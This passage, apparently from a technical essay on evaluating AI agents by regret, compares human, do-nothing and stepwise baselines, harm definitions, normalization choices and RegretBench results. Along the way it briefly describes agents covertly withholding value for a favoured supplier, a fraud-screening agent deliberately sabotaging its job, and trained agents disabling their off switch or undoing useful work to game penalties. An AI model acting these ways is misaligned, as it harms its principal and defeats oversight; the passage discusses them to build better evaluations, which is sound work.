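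These details can change the interpretation of a regret figure. If a negotiator had ten minutes and no access to market prices while the agent had an hour and a search engine, a regret of −5 might reflect the test conditions rather than the agent. If ten negotiators took part, their average might be 70 while the best reached 90. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks researchers to justify using a human statistic other than the mean or the measure they use for the model. Comparing the agent's best attempt with the humans' average would favour the agent.

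If a human comparison isn't feasible or appropriate, evaluators following the standard should explain why and use another point of reference, such as the scores of earlier models or the judgement of experts. Comparing the agent with an earlier model measures progress since that model, but it doesn't show whether the principal would do better with a person.

### When the agent is better than the human

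Once an agent does better than the human, regret is negative however much value the agent withholds. If K is the agent's capability ceiling, then

$$V(\text{human}) - V(\text{agent}) = [K - V(\text{agent})] - [K - V(\text{human})]$$

The first term on the right is the shortfall, and the second is the agent's potential lead over the human. Regret is positive only when the shortfall exceeds this lead, so a more capable agent can withhold more without appearing worse than the human.

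Suppose a new version of C could reach 98 in the negotiation, where the old version could reach 80, but still delivers 75:

| | Capability ceiling | Value delivered | Shortfall | Regret against the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version of C | 80 | 75 | 5 | −5 |
| New version of C | 98 | 75 | 23 | −5 |

The new version might be accepting worse terms from suppliers that its developer favours. The principal is still right to prefer it to the human negotiator, who would get her 70 points, but she can't tell from comparing the two that she is missing 23 points.

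A capped score can also hide how far an agent outperforms the human. On ARC-AGI-3, an agent that needs half as many actions as the human gets the same level score as one that needs 10% fewer. In a forum comment, momom2 objects that the benchmark therefore can't measure superhuman performance and is close to a pass-or-fail test of whether an agent matches humans. The foundation introduced the cap because an agent that found a way to finish a 20-action level in 2 actions would otherwise score 100 times as much as the human on that level, which would outweigh its scores on the rest of the game. But when an agent is already near 100%, as Astra is with its second harness, the capped score can hardly show further gains or how much ability the agent left unused.

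Using a better human postpones the problem. Against the best expert, who reaches 95, both versions of C have a regret of 20, so the evaluator can see that a better result was possible. But the two regrets are still equal, because they depend only on the value delivered. And if the new version delivered 96 while a later one could have reached 99, even a comparison with the expert would show no shortfall.

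## Comparing the agent with doing nothing

To find out whether an agent did harm, an evaluator compares it with the do-nothing baseline. A comparison with a human can't settle this, because an agent that does worse than a human may still be better than no agent, and one that beats a human on average may still do damage in some tasks. Regret above zero against the do-nothing baseline means the principal would have been better off, on average, if the agent hadn't acted. If regret is zero or below, the agent left her no worse off on average, and any gain she missed is a benefit it failed to provide.

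In the invented example, doing nothing is worth 5 in the travel task and 40 in the negotiation, perhaps because the principal's old contract stays in force. The table gives each agent's gain over doing nothing, which is its regret with the sign reversed.

| | Negotiation | Travel | Net gain | Losses counted task by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | +35 | −3 | +32 | 3 |
| Agent A | +20 | +4 | +24 | 0 |
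| Agent B | +10 | −1 | +9 | 1 |

C brings the largest net gain but also does the most harm, so counting only losses moves it from first place to last.

An agent with the right goal can still do harm if its ability is limited. B's ceiling in the travel task is 4, so even the best trip it can book is worse than booking nothing, which scores 5. This assumes that B has to book something. If B could decline the task, its ceiling would be 5, and the point it loses by booking its best trip would count as unused ability.

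### How much weight to give losses

A principal may want losses to count for more than gains. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of an action as the utility a person loses compared with a default action, or zero if she loses none. Benefit is the utility she gains, or zero if she gains none. They prove that the expected gain over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm, and propose subtracting a further λ for each unit of harm.

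If we treat each task in the example as a single case, C scores 32 − 3λ and A scores 24. A scores higher when λ is above 8/3, which means a point lost counts more than about 3.7 times as much as a point gained.

An average can hide harm. Richens and colleagues describe two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

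| | Patients who survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment who would have lived without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, both treatments have a regret of −0.3 against no treatment, but only the second harms anyone. Similarly, C's average of 75 in the negotiation could include some contracts worth less than 40. An evaluator can't detect this kind of harm from survival rates alone, because doing so requires knowing what would have happened to the same patient without treatment.

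Reducing such harm can require little loss of benefit. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

Measuring harm against a default also avoids blaming an agent for bad luck. Suppose Alice has money in the stock market, and her assistant can make a trade that adds $10 to her return for certain. If the assistant penalizes all variation in her return, it never makes the trade and may cancel her investment, because the market can still fall after the trade. An assistant that penalizes only harm relative to leaving her investment alone has no reason to cancel it, since Alice would have suffered those market losses anyway.

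### Three definitions of doing nothing

"Doing nothing" can mean several things once an agent has taken more than one action. Research on side effects, meaning unwanted changes that an agent causes while doing its task, offers three definitions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare them:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
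- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues use these baselines in training, where they subtract from the agent's reward a penalty that grows with the difference between the current state and the baseline. An evaluator measuring regret has to choose among the same baselines, but some of the problems change because regret compares values instead of states.

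Using the starting state as the baseline penalizes an agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Agents trained with two of the three penalties did so. Under both inaction baselines, they left the dish alone, because the customer would also have eaten it if the agent had done nothing.

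The same mistake can make a gain look like a loss when we calculate regret. Suppose the principal's old contract was worth 55 when B started negotiating, but rising prices would have reduced it to 40 if B had done nothing. B gets her 50. Its regret is 5 against the starting state and −10 against inaction, and only the second figure measures what B did for her.

The inaction baseline can give an agent an incentive to undo its own useful work. In another simulation, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so saving it makes the world differ from the baseline, and the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the difference lasts. Under several of the penalties, the agent learned to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

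This happens because the penalty applies to improvements as well as damage. If the principal values an intact vase at 10 and a broken one at 0, saving the vase has a regret of −10, and putting it back raises the regret to 0. An evaluator would repeat the mistake only by treating the regret closest to zero as the best.

But regret against inaction can miss damage. Suppose A wins a contract worth 60 and then cancels it, which restores the old contract worth 40. A's regret over the whole task is 0, although its last action cost the principal 20.

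The stepwise baseline reveals that loss. Write N(s) for the value of doing nothing from situation s onwards. The regret of one step is the value of doing nothing before it minus the value of doing nothing after it. Over T steps, these regrets add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} [N(s_{t-1}) - N(s_t)] = N(s_0) - N(s_T)$$

The terms in between cancel, which leaves the regret against never having acted, so the stepwise baseline gives the same total as the inaction baseline. If chance affects the outcome, this holds on average. The stepwise baseline also shows which action caused the damage, because it scores each step separately. For A, the steps are −20 and +20.

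### When letting go of the wheel is the baseline

The stepwise baseline fails when doing nothing at any moment would cause a disaster. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where it would crash if it did nothing. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because a crash would have spilled it too.

Suppose a safe trip is worth 10, a safe trip with spilled coffee 8, and a crash −100. While the car is still on the road, doing nothing leads to a crash and is worth −100 whether or not the agent has spilled the coffee, so the spill has a regret of 0. The spill affects only the agent's total gain over the baseline, which is 108 instead of 110. If the baseline is instead a driver who follows the road, its value drops from 10 to 8 when the coffee spills, so the spill has a regret of 2.

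Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that the ordinary inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver in a moving car. An expert could design a safe policy instead, but Lindner et al. note that this takes time and isn't always possible. An evaluator might use the system that the agent replaced, or a policy that safely hands control back to a person.

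Stepwise losses can also overstate the harm done by an agent that cleans up after itself. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The stepwise penalty for opening the door includes the broken vase even if the agent then closes the door. The sum of the regrets is still correct, because closing the door cancels the penalty for opening it, but an evaluator who adds up only the losses will count the vase as broken. Evaluators should therefore measure harm over the whole task and use the separate steps to find its cause.

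Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, uses the stepwise baseline without requiring the principal's utility. It penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. With n such goals, the basic penalty for moving to state s instead of the baseline state s′ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |V_i(s') - V_i(s)|$$

where V_i is the highest value the agent could still reach for goal i. If an action lowers this value from 8 to 5 for one goal and raises it from 4 to 6 for another, the penalty is (3 + 2)/2, or 2.5. Turner found that even randomly generated goals made agents behave conservatively.

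An evaluator who doesn't know what the principal wants can use the measure to detect large changes. It differs from regret because it also penalizes changes she would welcome. Penalizing changes in both directions had one advantage in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments with the inaction baseline. Agents disabled their off switch when they were penalized only for lowering these values, but not when they were penalized for any change.

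### How the default decides what counts as harm

Even with a clear definition of inaction, we may not want to compare every agent with it. Richens and colleagues imagine a patient who dies without treatment. If a bystander with no duty of care failed to treat him, the natural default is no treatment, so the bystander did no harm. If a doctor failed to treat him, against clinical guidelines, the default is the treatment the guidelines require. If that is Treatment 1, the patient would have had a 60% chance of living, so the doctor's expected harm is 0.6, even though the doctor did the same thing as the bystander.

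*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility instead of a default action. Under its definition, an event harms someone if it causes her to end up below the default utility and an alternative would have caused a better outcome. For example, a diner who decides not to tip his waiter harms him in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and getting one is the default, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip.

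A follow-up, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures the size of the harm from the default or the outcome of the alternative, whichever is lower:

$$\text{harm} = \max(0,\; \min(d, U(\text{alternative})) - U(\text{actual}))$$

where d is the default utility. If there are several alternatives, the largest result counts. For example, if a 20% tip is worth 0.2 and is the default, a diner who leaves 5% when he could have left 30% does a harm of 0.15. Against the best he could have done, the waiter's regret would be 0.25.

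We can apply the same formula to the negotiation, using the agents' values as outcomes and each agent's ceiling as its best alternative. With a default of 40, no agent does any harm. If the principal paid for professional work, the default might be the human's 70. The harm is then 10 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. B's harm is small because B could not have reached more than 52.

Neither definition has a general rule for choosing the default, and both groups see this flexibility as an advantage. But Beckers and colleagues object that under Richens and colleagues' definition, someone who takes the default action can never do harm. They imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and causes a rare allergic reaction. Responding to a similar case, Richens and colleagues argue that the default should be no treatment, because the question is whether the medicine was harmful.

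Regret also depends on which alternatives were available. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. It steers into a safety fence instead, which injures Bob, the driver. Hitting the fence has a utility of 0.5, a collision 0 and no injury 1. The car's regret is −0.5 compared with doing nothing. Bob says he could have avoided both the fence and the stationary car if the car had alerted him, but the manufacturer assumes that drivers need 10 seconds to react. If Bob is right, the regret is +0.5 compared with alerting him. The formal definition can't settle whether he would have reacted fast enough.

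An agent's regret against doing nothing can also be zero if someone else would have done the same damage. In one of Richens and colleagues' cases, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. Bob loses the clubs either way, so Alice's regret is zero. Alice can still be blamed under both accounts if we keep Eve's actual behaviour fixed. Eve didn't steal the clubs, so Bob would have kept them if Alice hadn't stolen them either. Likewise, an agent that leaks a password another program was about to leak can have zero regret even though it caused the leak.

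### How an incomplete goal can leave the principal worse off

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives conditions under which a capable agent eventually leaves its principal worse off than if it had done nothing. The principal cares about several attributes of the world, but the goal she gives the agent, called the proxy, omits at least one. In this model nothing changes unless the agent acts, so the starting state and inaction are the same baseline.

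Suppose she cares about savings and about her supplier's goodwill. Both start at 0, and her utility is their sum. The agent's goal mentions only savings, and saving p points costs p²/10 points of goodwill. At 5 points of savings she is 2.5 points better off, but further savings cost more than they are worth. The agent continues until goodwill can't fall any further:

| Lowest possible goodwill | Savings | Principal's utility |
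|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| −10 | 10 | 0 |
| −40 | 20 | −20 |
| −250 | 50 | −200 |

The theorem says that for any level of utility u, however low, the principal ends up at or below u if three conditions hold:

- The agent keeps optimizing until its proxy is as high as it can get, or rises without limit.
- Some attribute that the proxy leaves out can fall far enough.
- For every level of utility, the set of possible states that are at least that good is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

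Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that utility rises with every attribute and that a shared constraint forces trade-offs between attributes. They prove that the compactness condition is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee of loss to hold for every incomplete proxy.

An evaluator who stops a test early can therefore get the wrong sign for the agent's regret. In the table's example, regret against doing nothing is −2.5 when the agent has saved 5 points and +20 when it has saved 20.

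The loss disappears if the agent has to keep every unmentioned attribute constant and its proxy matches the principal's utility under that restriction. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain for her, but attributes that nobody has listed are hard to protect. Another remedy is to let her stop the agent or change its goal at regular intervals. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if she assumes the worst about how the agent will pursue any goal, the most she can guarantee is a gain of 0, by switching it off immediately.

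### Guaranteeing an improvement when the effect is uncertain

Caution can have a similar result even when the goal is correct. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, study how to decide who should receive a treatment, such as job training, using past data. People who chose the training may have been more motivated than those who didn't, so the data give only a range for its effect. The policy with the best guaranteed improvement over treating nobody treats a person only if the lowest possible effect is above zero. (This assumes that the policy can treat each type of person separately.)

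Suppose a travel agent's records show that a trip is worth between 46 and 54 if the agent leaves the booking alone, and between 48 and 56 if it rebooks. The effect of rebooking could be anything from 48 − 54 = −6 to 56 − 46 = +10. Three cautious rules disagree about what to do:

| What the rule protects | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement over leaving the booking alone | −6 is below 0 | Leave it |
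| The size of the possible mistake | Rebooking could lose 6, leaving it could miss 10 | Rebook |
| The lowest possible outcome | 48 is above 46 | Rebook |

Jin and colleagues also allow other baselines. If the agent's existing policy is to rebook every trip, leaving a booking alone could change its value by anything from −10 to +6, so the agent keeps rebooking. An agent that has to guarantee an improvement stays with its baseline whenever it doesn't know whether a change would help or hurt, so the same evidence can lead to opposite actions under different baselines.

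In data from an American job-training programme, a policy that ignored hidden differences between people would have trained nearly everyone. As Jin and colleagues allowed for larger hidden differences, their method selected fewer people for training.

### Whether failing to help should be free

An agent that never acts has a regret of zero by definition. In the invented example, it would tie with A for the smallest losses, ahead of B and C, although it would leave the principal with only 45 of the 110 points available. Critics can fairly object that this reference does not penalize an agent for failing to help.

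The problem is more serious when the agent's job is to prevent harm. Suppose a company uses an agent to stop fraudulent payments, and the agent deliberately lets them all through. Its regret against doing nothing is zero, because doing nothing also lets them through. An evaluator who used only this reference would miss the sabotage.

One reply is that the objection applies mainly to counting losses or to a pass-or-fail test. Net gain rewards help, so the agent that never acts scores 0 while A scores 24. But net gain doesn't show how much help an agent withheld, and the evaluator needs the capability ceiling to measure that.

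Another reply is to choose a default that reflects the agent's duties, as with the doctor and the bystander. The default for the fraud agent could be the system it replaced, so that letting through any fraud the old system would have stopped counts as harm. Richens and colleagues also note that failing to benefit someone can be morally wrong even if it isn't harm.

However, regret means something different when the default is higher than inaction. In the negotiation, A has a regret of 10 against the professional's 70, but the principal would lose 20 points if A stopped acting. An evaluator who calls that regret "harm" could lead her to switch off an agent that is helping her. He should report only regret against inaction as harm, and describe regret against a higher default as a failure to meet that standard.

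## Normalizing by the range between random and best play

Regret in points can't be compared across tasks unless a point is worth the same to the principal in each. To put regrets from different tasks on one scale, an evaluator can divide each by the distance between the best possible policy and a floor in the same task:

$$\text{normalized regret} = \frac{V(\text{best}) - V(\text{agent})}{V(\text{best}) - V(\text{floor})}$$

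An agent scores 0 if it does as well as the best policy, 1 if it does only as well as the floor, and more than 1 if it does worse. In the negotiation, the best policy is worth 100 and random play 0, so agent A, which is worth 60, has a normalized regret of 0.4.

This ratio doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of the utility function. If the evaluator replaces the utility U by aU + b, with a greater than 0, every value V becomes aV + b and the ratio becomes

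$$\frac{(aV(\text{best}) + b) - (aV(\text{agent}) + b)}{(aV(\text{best}) + b) - (aV(\text{floor}) + b)} = \frac{a\,(V(\text{best}) - V(\text{agent}))}{a\,(V(\text{best}) - V(\text{floor}))}$$

The constant b cancels in each subtraction, and the multiplier a cancels in the division. In the earlier example, where the evaluator multiplies every utility by 3 and adds 50, A's regret and the range from random play to the best policy both triple, so A's normalized regret stays at 0.4. Normalized regret also stays the same if the evaluator uses a different a and b in each task.

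But the constant must be the same for every policy. Suppose an evaluator adds 1 point per message to a negotiation score. A policy that settles after three messages gains 3 points, and one that talks for ten messages gains 10. That changes which policies are better, so normalizing can't undo it.

The top of the scale can also be a score other than that of best play. Using a human's score gives one minus the human-normalized score, and using the highest score the agent is capable of gives one minus Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness.

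### Why dividing by the best value alone fails

A simpler ratio divides regret by the best value, which seems to give the share of the possible value that the agent missed. Turner calls this relative regret and points out that it changes when we add a constant to the reward. The table shows what happens to agents A and C in the negotiation:

| Constant added to every utility | Best value | A's regret ÷ best value | C's regret ÷ best value |
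|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| −90 | 10 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| −120 | −20 | −2.00 | −1.25 |

The principal's preferences are the same in every row. In the last row, A has the lower ratio although C is the better agent, because dividing by a negative number reverses the order. This can easily happen if the evaluator measures utility as a loss, so that every value is negative. If the constant were −100, the best value would be 0 and the ratio would be undefined.

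Dividing by the best value treats a utility of 0 as the floor, even if the evaluator chose the zero point arbitrarily. This is harmless when the policy we want as the floor has a utility of 0. For example, if utility is the profit from a trade, an agent that makes no trade earns 0, so the ratio is normalized regret with not trading as the floor.

### Turner's proportional regret

Turner's own measure, proportional regret, uses the worst policy as the floor:

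$$\text{proportional regret} = \frac{V(\text{best}) - V(\text{agent})}{V(\text{best}) - V(\text{worst})}$$

The label "norm" on each value in his formula means that he multiplies the value by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. This turns a discounted total into an average reward per step. The label does not refer to division by a range. The factor 1 − γ is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels when γ is below 1. As γ approaches 1, it keeps the values finite.

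Turner proves that proportional regret stays the same under any positive affine transformation of the reward. In his setting, the agent acts forever, so adding a constant to the reward at every step adds the same amount to every policy's value. With γ at 0.99, an extra point per step adds 100 to each value, including the best and the worst.

Reversing the principal's preferences turns a proportional regret of p into 1 − p, because the best and worst policies swap places. A has a proportional regret of 0.2 in the negotiation, so it would have 0.8 if the principal wanted the opposite of what we assumed. p and 1 − p can't both be below a half, which leads to the limit already described for a principal whose utility could be anything.

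The scale also lets Turner state guarantees that cover all reward functions at once. Raw regret can't have a useful guarantee of this kind, since multiplying the reward by a million multiplies the regret by a million. Suppose an agent explores for t steps without ever going further than k steps from its starting point, and people then correct it so that it follows the best policy. Turner proves that its proportional regret is at most

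$$1 - \gamma^{t+k}$$

for any reward function. With γ at 0.99, ten steps of exploration and five steps to return, the agent loses at most 14% of the range. The guarantee requires that the agent can always get back to where it started. If its first action commits it to one of two outcomes and the principal might want either, the later correction comes too late, and the agent may lose the whole range.

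### How STARC scales worst-case regret

The same denominator appears in work on comparing reward functions. Developers often train an agent on a reward function learned from people's judgments. The learned function may differ from the true one, so developers want to know how much true value the agent could lose by optimizing the learned one.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of measures of the distance d between two reward functions. Let J be the expected return of a policy under the true reward. If the learned reward rates policy 2 at least as highly as policy 1, then switching from 1 to 2 costs at most

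$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \left(\max_{\pi} J(\pi) - \min_{\pi} J(\pi)\right) \cdot d$$

where U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two reward functions. The term in brackets is the range from the worst policy to the best. Skalse and colleagues put it on the right instead of dividing by it because it can be zero. If U were 2 and the distance 0.05, the switch could cost at most 10% of the range, which would be 20 points in the negotiation. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so a large distance means that some such switch really would be costly.

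EPIC, an earlier measure by Gleave and colleagues, has a similar upper bound. But that bound scales regret by the size of the reward function, meaning the square root of the sum of squared rewards over all combinations of state, action and next state. Skalse and colleagues object that this size can be enormous even if the choice of policy hardly matters.

Suppose every policy earns 1,000 points for logging in and then between 0 and 1 for everything else it does. An agent that earns 0.1 of that last point has a regret of 0.9. Divided by the size of the reward function, which is about 1,000, that regret is less than 0.1%. But the agent could affect only 1 point, and it lost 90% of it. Savage subtracted a reference to remove payoffs that the choice can't affect, but dividing by the size of the reward function puts them back in the denominator.

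Comparing reward functions without any scaling is worse still. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how wrong a reward function can be when researchers infer it from a person's behaviour using a faulty model of that behaviour. Skalse and Abate note that a reward function and the same function multiplied by 1,000 can be very far apart numerically, although they rank all policies alike. Multiplying a reward function by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions that are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore use a STARC measure instead.

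In an experiment on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC measure correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. This is only weak evidence for dividing by the range, because regret in the experiment was already on the scale Skalse and colleagues prefer, and the two measures differed mainly in the method used to identify reward functions that rank policies alike.

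### Random play or the worst policy as the floor

Turner and Skalse and colleagues both use the worst policy. Random play is the main alternative, and the choice can change which agent looks best. These are the normalized regrets in the invented example:

| | Negotiation, random floor | Travel, random floor | Mean | Negotiation, worst floor | Travel, worst floor | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
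| Agent A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| Agent B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.155 |
| Agent C | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 0.08 | 0.1025 |

A is far ahead and C is nearly last with the random floor, but C is just ahead of A with the worst floor. A ranks ahead of C only if the negotiation's range is more than about 2.1 times the travel task's. It is 10 times as large with the random floor but only twice as large (200 against 100) with the worst floor.

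Random play isn't directed at any goal. An agent that scores above 1 does worse than random play, which suggests that it is systematically doing something the principal doesn't want. It may have the wrong goal, or the right goal and a mistaken belief about how to achieve it.

But scores with this floor have no common maximum. The worst policy scores 2 in the negotiation and 10 in the travel task, although the principal loses 200 points in the first and only 100 in the second. A single very bad result in the travel task could therefore dominate an agent's mean score.

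The worst floor keeps every score between 0 and 1, but a single catastrophic option can shrink the differences between the scores of all the other options. In the travel task, that option is the payment leak, which none of the three agents caused. If the leak were impossible and the worst booking were worth −10, C's travel score would be 0.40 instead of 0.08, and A would again have the lowest mean.

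The more dangerous a task is, the less an agent's ordinary mistakes in it count. If the leak were worth −900, C's travel score would fall below 0.01, and the ranking would depend almost entirely on the negotiation. When agents' scores are close, smaller changes can also alter the ranking. A would overtake C if the leak were worth −83 instead of −90, and few principals could estimate the harm of a leak that precisely.

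An example from the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) shows that the same failure can look very different depending on which of the two floors is used. An agent moves between three states, earning 0 in the first, −1 in the second and a large reward in the third. It can reach the third state only through the second, and then has to start again. Leaving the first state usually takes many attempts.

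Suppose each attempt to leave succeeds 1% of the time and the third state is worth 100. The best policy always tries to move on and averages 0.97 per step. A policy that moves or stays at random averages 0.48. The worst policy waits in the second state forever and averages −1.

Now suppose a developer gives the second state a small reward, say 5, because it is on the way to the goal. Under this incorrect reward, waiting there earns 5 per step, while moving on earns only about 1 on average. An agent trained on it therefore waits and gets the lowest possible true reward, which is why Van Roy calls such a policy severely misaligned.

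This agent's normalized regret is exactly 1 with the worst policy as the floor and about 4 with a random policy as the floor. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent did as badly as possible would use the first figure. The second means that random behaviour would have served the principal much better, which is easier to interpret when no real agent would follow the worst policy.

### What random play means for a language agent

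In a board game, random play means choosing each legal move with equal probability. Everitt and colleagues could do something similar in their blocks tasks by stacking blocks at random. For an agent that writes text and uses software tools, at least three policies could serve as random play:

- An agent that produces random tokens, the fragments of words from which language models build text, writes gibberish. The software will reject nearly everything it does, so its value may be about the same as doing nothing.
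- An agent that makes random tool calls sends valid commands with random contents. It might book a flight to the wrong city or cancel a contract, so it can do real harm.
- An agent that answers immediately does the obvious thing without gathering any information, such as accepting the first offer.

Suppose the 0 for random play in both tasks came from random tool calls. Suppose also that the supplier's first offer is worth 20 and the first flight on the list is worth 4. If random tokens change nothing, their values are those of doing nothing, 40 and 5. The mean normalized regrets are then:

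| Floor | Value in negotiation | Value in travel | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tool calls | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| Immediate answer | 20 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Random tokens | 40 | 5 | 0.43 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

A comes first in every row, but B and C swap places twice. B and C also appear to do worse than random on average if the floor is random tokens, and much better if it is random tool calls.

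The value of random tool calls also depends on how the software presents its tools. If an agent has nine tools for searching and one for paying, a tenth of its random calls are payments. Merging the nine search tools into one would raise that to half, even though the agent could still do the same things. An evaluator using this floor should therefore say how they sampled the tools and their inputs.

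An immediate answer is often the most informative floor for an assistant, because a real product might give one. The score then measures how much the agent gained by doing more. But an immediate answer is already directed behaviour, and for an easy request it may be nearly as good as the best policy.

### How RegretBench uses an immediate answer as the floor

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this floor in RegretBench, a benchmark for how language models handle ambiguous requests. For example, a user might ask when the United Liberal Party was formed, but several countries have had a party of that name. The model can ask which one the user means, or answer and risk being wrong.

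Each request has a list of possible meanings, and a program picks one at random as the true one. A simulated user answers the model's questions accordingly. The model writes freely, and the benchmark's software works out whether each question would help to distinguish the possible meanings. The reward for a conversation is

$$\text{reward} = \text{success} - \text{cost} - \text{penalties}$$

Success is 1 if the model settles on the right meaning and 0 otherwise. The cost rises with the amount of text the model produces. The penalties cover failures such as asking irrelevant questions, asking again once the meaning is clear, or never giving an answer.

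The reference policy is a planner that knows the possible meanings and the questions that distinguish them, but not which meaning is the true one. For each request, Ta and colleagues calculate

$$\text{normalized regret} = \frac{\text{reward}(\text{planner}) - \text{reward}(\text{model})}{\max(\text{reward}(\text{planner}) - \text{reward}(\text{best immediate answer}),\; \varepsilon)}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero when asking a question gains nothing.

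Suppose a request has two possible meanings. An immediate answer is right half the time, so it earns about 0.5. The planner asks one short question and earns 0.98. A model that asks the same question but writes at length might earn 0.80, so its regret is 0.18. Dividing by 0.48, the gap between the planner and an immediate answer, gives a normalized regret of 0.375. If the request had four possible meanings, an immediate answer would earn only about 0.25, so its regret would be higher, but its normalized regret would be 1 in both cases.

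Ta and colleagues tested models on questions adapted from two collections of ambiguous questions, with a cooperative simulated user and at most five questions per conversation. The table gives some of their results, plus a last column with the sum of reward and regret.

| Model | Success | Questions asked | Reward | Regret | Normalized regret | Reward + regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.6586 | 0.3395 | 0.5625 | 0.998 |
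| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.6584 | 0.3373 | 0.5823 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.6243 | 0.3715 | 0.6436 | 0.996 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.4386 | 0.5568 | 0.9722 | 0.995 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.002 | 0.2736 | 0.6230 | 1.0164 | 0.897 |
| K2Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.2355 | 5.2312 | 8.7523 | 0.996 |

Accuracy alone would be misleading. Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning about as often as GPT-4.1, but it asked more questions and wrote more, so it did barely better than an immediate answer. K2Think V2 was right in about three-quarters of conversations but produced so much text that its regret was nearly nine times that of an immediate answer. K2-V2 almost never asked a question, so its score is close to 1.

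GPT-4.1 has lower regret than Gemini 3.1 Pro but higher normalized regret. This could be because GPT-4.1 lost more on requests where asking could gain little, which normalizing weights more heavily. However, the comparison has a problem.

### Whether the models faced the same requests

Regret in RegretBench is the planner's reward minus the model's, so adding a model's reward to its regret gives the planner's average reward. If every model faced the same requests, this sum should be the same in every row. It is between 0.995 and 0.998 for all the models in the main comparison except K2-V2, where it is 0.897.

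The K2-V2 row probably covers different requests or was scored differently in some other way. For instance, its averages may leave out failed conversations. Subtracting K2-V2's cost and penalties from its success rate also gives only 0.067, far below its reported reward of 0.274, while the same calculation reproduces the rewards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1. An error in the table could explain both discrepancies. Either way, K2-V2's regret can't safely be compared with the others.

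A smaller difference affects the comparison between the top two models. GPT-4.1 has a slightly lower reward than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't have a lower regret if both are measured against the same planner on the same requests. The sums differ by 0.0024, which is more than GPT-4.1's 0.0022 lead in regret. That lead therefore seems to come from a slightly different reference. The published averages don't show whether normalizing reversed the order.

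The sums agreed closely when Ta and colleagues tested Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick with less helpful users. They were 0.9903 for both models with a user who gave vague answers, and 0.9887 and 0.9886 with a user who sometimes contradicted himself. These users lowered the planner's reward by less than 0.01, but with the contradictory user, Qwen's reward fell from 0.57 to 0.40 and its normalized regret rose from 0.75 to almost exactly 1.

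The sums also suggest that the planner is a very demanding reference. It averages a reward of about 0.996 out of a possible 1, so it almost always finds the right meaning with almost no penalty. Even the model with the smallest text penalty in the main comparison lost 0.099 of reward for the text it wrote, about a quarter of its regret. Some of that penalty may be unavoidable when conversing in ordinary language, and a reference that included the unavoidable part would give every model a lower regret.

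Ta and colleagues warn that regret here is relative to the benchmark, and that the software may wrongly mark a useful question as irrelevant. They add that in high-stakes settings, an extra question to confirm the user's meaning may be worth asking.

In a separate test on shopping requests, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.99, Qwen 3.5 Flash 1.07 and Grok 4.1 Fast 2.01. Maverick did best of the three, but it gained almost nothing over recommending a product immediately. Its reward of 0.47 would be hard to interpret without the floor for comparison.

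### When a small range distorts the average

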